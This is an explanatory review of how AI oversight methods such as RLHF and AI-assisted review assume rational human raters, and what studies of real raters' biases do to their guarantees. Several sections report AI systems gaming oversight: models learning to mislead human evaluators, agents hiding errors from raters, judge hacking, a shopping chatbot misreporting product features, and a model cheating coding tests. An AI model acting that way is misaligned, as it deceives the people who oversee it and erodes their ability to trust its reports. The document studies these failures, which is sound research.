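# How AI oversight schemes assume rational overseers and users, and what evidence about real people does to their guarantees

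## What these schemes take an overseer to be, and how people differ

Human oversight of AI means using people's judgment to train an AI system, to check its work or to stop it. Companies that build chatbots pay people to say which of two answers is better. A programmer who lets an AI agent change code may have to approve each command before the agent runs it. The person whose judgment is used is called the overseer. An overseer who compares outputs is also called a rater, and one who decides between two AI systems that argue against each other is called a judge.

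An overseer's answers are useful to a machine only with an assumption about what they mean. When a rater picks answer A over answer B, a designer training on that choice has to decide whether it shows that A is better or only that A came first on the screen. Every oversight scheme therefore contains a model of the person, sometimes as a term in a formula and sometimes as a premise in a proof. This model matters more as AI systems take on work that people could not check unaided. Researchers call the methods for supervising such work scalable oversight.

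### Five schemes and what the person supplies

Developers commonly shape chatbots by training them on human comparisons, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two outputs and supplies only a choice between them. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to many such choices so that it predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), ordinary practice makes the strong assumption that judgments are interchangeable across raters, framings and contexts, and that one rater's choice per pair is therefore enough.

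In AI-assisted review, the person still gives the verdict, with help from an AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried two kinds of help. In one, raters chose among up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. In the other, an AI model split the task into parts, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. The person contributes by giving the right verdict where the machine's own would have been wrong.

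In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still tell which side's argument is flawed.

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer from the person's behavior. That behavior can be of any kind, including instructions, corrections and reaching for the off switch.

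Engagement-based recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video or post, rank items by how likely a user is to click, watch or reply. Users mostly don't mean these actions as instructions. Inferring what users want from this behavior relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

### The maximizer, the noisy chooser and the oracle

The simplest model of a person is the perfect maximizer, who always takes the option with the highest value. Each choice is then a hard constraint that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every rejected one, and a single mistake makes the constraints false.

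Most work on learning from people uses a softer version. A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a fixed number β. For two options A and B with values r(A) and r(B), the formula is:

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B. At β = 0 the person picks at random, at β = 1 they pick A 73% of the time, and at β = 3 they pick A 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the noisy chooser becomes the perfect maximizer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common model sets β to 1, and that choices alone cannot reveal it. This is because β appears in the formula only multiplied by the gap in value, so a careful rater who sees a small difference and a careless rater who sees a large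 one can produce the same data.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the formula to many kinds of behavior by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred that it stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. They also give a reason for the exponential form. If we assume only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, the least committal distribution over that person's choices is the Boltzmann one, and a wider margin means a lower β.

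The oracle is a different idealization. In a proof, an oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can consult but not inspect, and in the theory of debate it stands for human judgment. It gives correct or incorrect answers to small questions and has no values or wants. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, observe that current scalable oversight protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They argue that experts will still disagree on some subtasks of hard research questions. Splitting up such a question still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but whether that is true of these questions is still open.

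Research on systems that pass difficult cases to a person makes a milder form of the same assumption. Shi and colleagues describe the person in such systems as a "static oracle", someone whose competence stays the same whatever help the system offers. Their data from 416 raters suggest that competence changes with help. With AI assistance, groups of raters corrected fewer of the model's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. The records do not show that raters were randomly assigned to the assisted and unassisted groups, so the comparison does not establish what caused the drop.

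### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

People make mistakes under all of these schemes, and the designers know it. The pattern of these mistakes is what matters for a scheme. Averaging many answers reduces random error, which varies from one answer to the next, but not systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time.

Take a yes-or-no question and a judge who gets it right with probability p. Ask 25 times and go with the majority. The majority is right when at least 13 answers are, which has probability

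Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(25 − k)

where C(25, k) counts the ways to choose which k answers are the right ones. For a judge who is right 60% of the time this comes to about 85%. For one who is right 40% of the time it comes to about 15%. The same procedure that rescues the first judge ruins the second, and asking more often widens the distance between them. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the judge remembers the first answer and repeats it 24 times, the majority is right exactly as often as a single answer, and raters who share a blind spot come close to the same situation.

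People can do worse than chance on some questions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a famous example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They are then asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A panel of 25 would very probably make the same mistake. Anchoring, the pull of a value or answer seen first on later judgment, can also lead several people to the same error. Horter and colleagues give the example of a physician who sees asthma in a patient's chart and discounts later signs of heart failure.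 A colleague who starts from the same chart is liable to do the same.

The Boltzmann formula cannot represent such a rater, because with two options and any β above zero, it always gives the better one more than half the choices. If raters pick the worse option 60% of the time, a model fitted to their choices at β = 1 will assign that option the higher value, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. More data of the same sort will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the error. Horter and colleagues describe using a fixed β as treating every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform noise.

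In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in two RLHF datasets that raters' inconsistency was systematic and skewed ratings in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The flips alone are weak evidence of a skew, because a close vote can flip when any few raters are removed. The shift in the mean is stronger evidence, because removing errors scattered evenly around the right rating would have left the mean roughly unchanged.

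### Errors that drift and errors that a system finds

The distinction so far treats a person's error rate as fixed, but it can change with time or load. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds a variable s for the rater's state to the Boltzmann model, so that the values behind a choice differ between, say, a rested rater and a distressed one. The training data then record an average over the raters' states. If the shifts are independent and centered on a stable preference, they act like extra noise and their effect fades as the data grow, but if one state persists and pushes judgments one way, its effect remains even with more data.

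A hypothetical rater might be right 70% of the time when fresh and 40% when tired. If the rater is fresh for two thirds of the answers, average accuracy is 60%, and a majority vote helps. If the rater is fresh for only one third, the average is 50%, and the vote is no better than chance. Below one third, the vote makes accuracy worse. These differences come from fatigue, with no change in the rater's ability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but do not measure how large such shifts are among real raters.

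The arithmetic above assumes that the questions a judge receives are unrelated to the judge's weaknesses. This assumption does not hold for an AI system trained for approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training removes the mistakes that people notice and rewards the ones they approve.

Selection alone can leave a system with mostly wrong answers, even when the judge is excellent by most standards. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate answers to a hard question is right, and a judge approves every right answer and just 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge approves one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so a system that searches until it wins approval delivers a wrong answer about 91% of the time. A system that learns which wrong answers pass can skip the search. Judge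 hacking means winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right, and a low average error rate offers little protection against it.

### Why designers use a false premise

A guarantee in this field is a conditional result. If the person behaves as the model assumes, the scheme delivers a stated outcome. Evidence that people behave otherwise removes some or all of the reason to expect that outcome, depending on how the proof uses the assumption, but it does not refute the result.

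The idealized premise is still defensible, because often there would be no theorem without it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a machine that watches someone who is still learning to act well and tries to infer what that person values. Assuming only that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy over the long run is generally not enough to recover the person's full preferences, because the learner's choices need not show how the inferior options rank against one another. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the paper bounds the largest error in the inferred values, and the bound depends on how often the learner visited each situation. The noise makes this possible. If a person always takes A over B, an observer can infer only that A is better, but if the person takes A 73% of the time, an observer who knows β can also infer how much better it is. The paper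 acknowledges that this is a poor description of limited human reasoning, since a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to err in exactly the right proportions.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) starts with a strong assumption and later weakens it. The paper considers a user, Alice, who talks with AI models before she acts. Its initial result requires that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her exact best action. A later version requires only that such a model could teach her roughly how good each action is, but it also assumes that Alice reports her beliefs honestly and chooses noisily, with probabilities that depend on each action's estimated value.

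The premise may be close enough. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy-rational model can approximate many known systematic biases, provided that β is learned from the person's behavior. A lower β can represent a bias that weakens the link between choice and value, but in a choice between two options it cannot represent one that reverses it. The paper also found that setting β too high is especially harmful. A machine that overestimates a person's consistency treats each of their mistakes as strong evidence of what they value. At β = 1, a person is 2.7 times as likely to pick A over B if A is better by 1 as they are if A is worse by 1. At β = 3, they are 20 times as likely.

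UK AISI's alignment team therefore expects theoretical guarantees to be one part of a safety case (the full argument that a system is safe), alongside tests of the system's behavior and internals. It expects empirical work, including cognitive science, to cover gaps such as the human input.

### What researchers want to know about the overseer

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that human judgments enter at every stage of training and supervision while their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

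- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification limited by the overseer's expertise

Some of these match the errors above. Biased judgment causes systematic error, limited attention is a likely source of error that changes with load, and limited expertise makes it possible for a system to find mistakes that nobody will catch. Contested values are different because where people want different things, there may be no single right answer for an average to approach, and calling the minority's ratings "error" would assume that the majority is right. A related workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, adds satisficing (settling for an option that seems good enough) and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option shifts the preference between two others. Psychologists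 have documented these distortions for decades, but according to the paper, researchers have rarely applied the findings to judgments of open-ended text.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an undated research agenda, proposes experiments on part of this. Its problem on systematic human error assumes that each output has a true quality, knowable in theory, which sets contested values aside. It also assumes that the AI model knows more about the task than the raters do and is stronger than any AI assistants they have. The agenda then lists eight questions.

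Two of the agenda's questions are whether to combine ratings from several people and whether to weight ratings by the raters' confidence. Pooling ratings reduces random error. Weighting by confidence could also reduce systematic error, but only if people are less sure when they are wrong. Another question is whether raters should discuss their preferences before rating, which might correct a shared mistake or spread one. Two more are whether extra time for reflection improves ratings enough to justify having fewer of them, and whether non-experts can pick up signs of trustworthiness in an AI's answers, as they sometimes can from a human expert's tone. The remaining three concern help from AI: whether people can tell when the strong model is wrong by questioning it, whether raters ignore weak AI assistants or follow them slavishly, and whether people can see which is right when one copy of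 the strong model criticizes another.

Two further items in the agenda concern the oracle and the tired rater. Scalable oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that a conclusion does not change when a few of its supporting judgments change slightly. Since proofs of stability may not be available, UK AISI wants experiments with human participants that make small changes and observe the effect on the result. It also wants studies of people who audit AI agents for sabotage, who must stay alert for rare harmful cases when nearly everything they see is harmless.

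## Training on human comparisons: how a rater's choices become a reward

The reward model in RLHF is a neural network that gives any output a score r. Developers adjust it until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, a form that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. For each choice of A over B, the fit tries to reduce

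loss = −ln( 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] )

If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores A higher by 2 and 2.13 when it scores B higher by 2, so the model changes most in response to choices it would have predicted wrongly. In the next step, optimization, the chatbot writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model does the scoring because human ratings are too expensive to collect at that scale.

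This procedure comes with a guarantee, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate from earlier work. If raters choose by the formula and see everything that happens, unlimited comparisons determine how much each course of events is worth, apart from a constant added to all of them. This works because the choice rates reveal the gaps in value, and the gaps are enough to identify the best behavior. Applied to a whole pool of raters, the fit assumes that:

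- all raters judge on one scale of value, which stays the same from day to day
- β is the same for every rater and every pair
- the order, wording and layout of the outputs have no effect on the choice
- raters see everything that matters to the value of an output

### A correct answer that loses

Suppose that one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and that being correct is worth 1. The correct answer is also 300 words shorter, and raters, without meaning to, add 0.5 for every 100 words. The correct answer's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.5, and the probability that a rater picks it is

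1 / [1 + exp(0.5)] ≈ 0.38

A reward model fitted to these choices will score the wrong answer about 0.5 higher than the correct one. The 95% confidence interval for the correct answer's lead runs from about −0.9 to −0.1 with 100 comparisons, and from −0.54 to −0.46 with 10,000. The true lead is +1, so the extra 9,900 comparisons only make the developers more certain of a wrong estimate. More careful raters (β = 3) would do worse, picking the correct answer just 18% of the time, because they apply the length bonus as reliably as everything else.

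Order effects are easier to deal with than length effects. Suppose the two answers are equally long, but raters add 1 to the score of whichever comes first. The correct answer then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If developers randomize the order, it wins 69% of the time overall, compared with 73% without the effect. Its fitted lead shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but it still gets the higher reward. Randomizing the order turns a systematic error into a random one, which developers can't do with length because it is a property of the answer itself.

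Comparing responses that differ only in length could give an estimate of how much raters favor length, which could then be subtracted from the reward. But the raters' choices don't show whether favoring length is a mistake, since some people want the extra detail. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI judges with human annotators in several languages, the annotators favored longer responses most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. That could be a bias toward length, or the longer responses could have been more relevant.

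### How consistent raters are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 59% for preferences they had first called slight and 74% for those they had called strong. With so few people and pairs, the overall rate could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

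The assumed model predicts roughly this result. Someone who picks the better answer with probability p, independently each time, will repeat a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. The formula also predicts that people will repeat slight preferences less often than strong ones. A repeat test can show that raters are noisy, but showing whether their errors are biased in one direction requires other tests.

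Agreement between raters is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The 50 participants in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of comparisons, only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own annotators had agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. A 63% agreement rate could come from two noisy raters with identical values who each pick the better answer about three times in four, or from two perfectly consistent raters who want different things. If a dataset has only one choice per pair, researchers cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

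Raters can give very different scores to prompts that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings from 100 people, on a 100-point scale, for three pairs of prompts, each pair expressing one request in two wordings. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In another dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but must still enter a number. Inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistencies, since they persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

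The less consistent raters also tended to rate prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), which is the paper's main evidence that the errors tend to be permissive. Part of that correlation may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will look both strict and reliable.

Raters may not notice when someone else changes their answer. In the main experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, each participant chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified the choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the rejected response labeled as the chosen one. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet.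 Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side while writing their justifications, so some of this is ordinary forgetting. The result means that a written justification is weak evidence that a choice reflected a settled preference, but it doesn't show that the original choices were bad.

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Pooled data can contain the same cycle even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each of those three preferences has a two-to-one majority, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same score. Choices without cycles can also fail to fit the model. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. *Multiple latent orderings better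 predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices broke this rule significantly in every dataset tested. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three AI judges. Neither result measures how often human raters make such choices.

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, but these judges make systematic errors too. In *PRIMEAPE*, they favored whichever response came first, for every criterion and language. When human annotators called a pair a tie and the AI judge did not, it picked the longer response 69% of the time. An AI judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched people's strong preferences in only 60% of cases. When *Aligning to Illusions* put 13 models under social pressure, the median model gave up its stated preference 91% of the time.

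Accuracy can also drift within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks individual people sorting small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, and another got worse in the second half and partly recovered. The authors chose these people because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators entered longer runs of identical labels in later batches, and the trend was clear for two of them. Agreement fell most steeply in the same batches.

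Raters' judgments do not always drift, though. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, included hidden repeats in its labeling task. When items were repeated, its two annotators kept 61 and 67 of their 80 labels. The rate at which they called items annoying barely changed within each batch, but one annotator's rate jumped between two batches labeled on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hidden repeats as an inexpensive check that any developer could add. They leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

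### How optimization turns an error into a target

In the worked example, the length bonus led to the wrong choice in one kind of comparison. Once a reward model has learned the bonus, a chatbot can add 5 to its score by writing 1,000 more words, five times what it gains from answering correctly. The reward model gives such an answer a high score if it extends the pattern it found in shorter answers, even though the raters may never have seen one that long and might have hated it.

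Reward models are usually judged by the share of human choices they predict correctly, but this measure can miss this kind of damage. *Aligning to Illusions* trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by less than one point. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters are also least likely to make the same choice again when the two responses are close.

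The paper then generated 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. One model had been trained with half its labels reversed, so it had learned nothing about quality. Its selections were no better than chance when judged by a model trained on clean labels. But the scores it gave them rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

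These experiments used artificial label errors and AI scoring. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what optimization does to human evaluators. They had people check the work of language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students, and paid them more for correct evaluations. The readers had three minutes to check each answer, and the students had ten minutes to check each program, which they could run.

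For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to evaluations of similar arguments and another fitted to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model for programming. The students typically tried only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong evaluations before RLHF | Wrong evaluations after RLHF |
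|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, if at all. With the first reward model, evaluators approved 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence from the passage, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgment is worse than guessing, so a majority vote among similar evaluators, which would have helped before training, would tend to raise the error rate further.

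The exact numbers warrant some caution because the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were already wrong 41% of the time before any optimization began. But the people whose reading-task evaluations were used for the first reward model had no time limit and were told to do their best. Nobody designed the reward to encourage deception, and training on it still produced a model that misled people more often.

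Later work extends the concern to tasks where nobody has correct answers to check against. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Much of this research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one. Reviewers' approval doesn't show that work on such tasks is correct, and training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss.

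The paper also gives several reasons why AI-generated research could be harder to check than human research. There will be more of it, its mistakes may not be the kind human reviewers expect, and some of its arguments may be beyond human understanding. Agents trained against the same reward model will share its biases, so ten papers that seem to support one another may all depend on one bad assumption. Human researchers seek approval too, but the paper claims that training makes AI agents seek it more.

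Scientists have often made bad judgments that later experiments exposed. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before giving it up. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The argument is less worrying to someone who expects early failures to be small and visible.

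The paper supports this claim with errors that people have already caught. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Such figures show that models sometimes try to pass tests without doing the work, but they can't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Measuring that requires tasks whose answers the experimenters know and the reviewers don't, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues propose more tests of this kind, such as giving non-experts problems that experts can check.

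### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with no bias toward length or position, can still produce a misleading reward if they cannot see everything that happened. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a rater who sees a blank log cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the errors.

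Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. A rater who thinks that one blank log in ten conceals a failure will value a blank log at −0.5. The rater will then choose a blank log over one that shows an error 97% of the time, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. The rater's estimate of one in ten may have been accurate at first, but it becomes too low as training rewards hidden failures and makes them more common.

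Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of only two ways for such training to go wrong. Let V be the true average value of an agent's behavior and V_seen its value as it appears to the rater. The two differ by the rater's average overestimate and average underestimate:

V_seen = V + overestimate − underestimate

Training on the ratings maximizes V_seen. Suppose that the trained behavior is not truly the best, and that the truly best behavior does not get the highest ratings. The trained behavior then has a higher V_seen and a lower V than the truly best behavior, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The paper calls the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. It calls the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to make its work look good. For example, an agent might print long logs that the rater dislikes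 reading, because a skeptical rater would otherwise assume that it had done nothing. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Developers who knew exactly what raters believed on seeing each log could sometimes solve the problem by accounting for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In four simulated cases, the standard method never learned the best behavior and the corrected method learned it in three, although the authors attribute one of those successes to luck. In other cases, even unlimited data are not enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers can therefore infer only an average value for the two from the rater's choices, and the reward model could assign an arbitrarily high value to success with errors suppressed. The authors call Boltzmann-rational choice an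 optimistic assumption and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters also can't see what happens after they give their rating. A shopper may rate a chatbot's advice about a television highly, then be disappointed when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RLHS*, propose delaying the rating until an AI model has simulated what the user would do with the advice and how it would turn out. Ordinary raters have to predict the outcome themselves, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome this way, though the simulation may still be inaccurate.

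They tested this on chatbots that advised shoppers, with a language model standing in for the raters during training. The shopper needed a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1 depending on the price. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' real outcomes got worse. One chatbot trained this way said two televisions met the 8K requirement when neither did.

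The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, each of whom used a chatbot trained on either immediate or delayed ratings.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

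Before learning the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen little difference. This is good evidence that the delay helps when the outcome is quick to simulate and easy to recognize, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues say that longer and more complex chains of consequences will need other forms of simulation. The method also addresses only what raters fail to foresee. A rater who likes long answers for their own sake could still prefer them after learning the outcome.

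### Teaching raters the formula

All the remedies so far leave how raters choose unchanged. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to get people to choose more like the formula used to interpret their choices.

When people compare sequences of actions, a designer has to decide what the Boltzmann formula should treat as the value of a sequence. The most common choice is partial return, the points earned within the sequence. Another is regret, which measures how far each move fell short of the best one available. One study used short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid, where each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle picking up a coin and wandering off, while another shows it heading for the goal without getting there. A sensible rater may prefer the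 second. If the designer used partial return, that preference would wrongly count as evidence that coins are bad.

In the first intervention, the researchers showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, and people's choices moved toward whichever quantity they saw. This requires knowing the reward already, so it can't be used in practice. Next, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, and their choices again moved toward it. When people learned the method in one game and then rated clips from another, only the partial-return training still affected their choices. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. Regret training also had less room to improve choices, because people without any training already chose much as the regret formula predicts.

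The simplest intervention changed only the question people were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one formula shifted people's choices significantly toward a different one.

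The researchers taught everyone the true point values beforehand, so these experiments can't show that raters' judgment improved. They measured how well the choices matched a formula, and how well the vehicle drove with the reward learned from those choices. A closer match didn't always lead to better driving. Training people in partial return made their choices fit the partial-return formula much better, but rewards learned from those choices led to near-perfect driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns.

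A better fit still helps when it prevents a misreading like the one about coins. It matters less for most current chatbot training, where raters judge single responses and these formulas differ little. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true values to teach raters. If raters who add 0.5 for every 100 words learned to apply the formula perfectly, the reward model would learn their length bonus more precisely.

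## Review with AI assistance: deferring to and anchoring on the machine's answer

Teaching people to choose differently can improve their ratings, and so can helping them check the answer with the AI that wrote it or a second model. A reviewer can question the model in a chat, read a critique of its answer, follow a list of points to research, or compare arguments for opposing answers.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone if the assistance is well designed. It also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

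### What the reviewer has to weigh

The scheme assumes that reviewers give the AI's help as much weight as it deserves. On a yes-or-no question, learning the answer of an AI that is right with probability m should change the odds a reviewer gives that answer as follows:

odds after = odds before × m / (1 − m)

An AI that is right 75% of the time should triple a reviewer's odds that its answer is correct, and one that is right 90% of the time should multiply them by nine. A reviewer whose own judgment is right 60% of the time starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of their own answer, which is too low to overrule either AI. If this reviewer knows only the AI's average accuracy, they should accept every answer. Review improves on accepting every answer only when the reviewer can tell that a particular answer is less reliable than usual.

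Several biases make that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Anchoring can have the same effect, whatever the source of the answer. Once the reviewer leans towards the answer, confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief, can discourage further checking.

### Reviewing a model that is right three times in four

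*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who had little relevant knowledge. The first, which an extended version of the paper (2025) describes in full, had 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and then gave new probabilities. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

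Half the participants could also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. Separately, half knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning strategy became at least 10 points more accurate on other questions.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. When the model's original answer was wrong, participants' final answers were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was right.

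Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, and another 12 had other causes, such as a participant entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the errors, and the researchers expect it to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

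Participants gave the model's answer less weight when it was wrong, but on average the chat still moved them towards the wrong answer. The researchers measured confidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Participants raised the log-odds of the model's answer by an average of 1.51 when its original answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone with no opinion who relied on the model's 75% record would raise them by ln 3, or 1.10.

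People with access to both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, though the latter comparison was unplanned. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The bonus had no significant effect either. It rewarded strategies that an AI could copy rather than correct answers, and nobody earned it.

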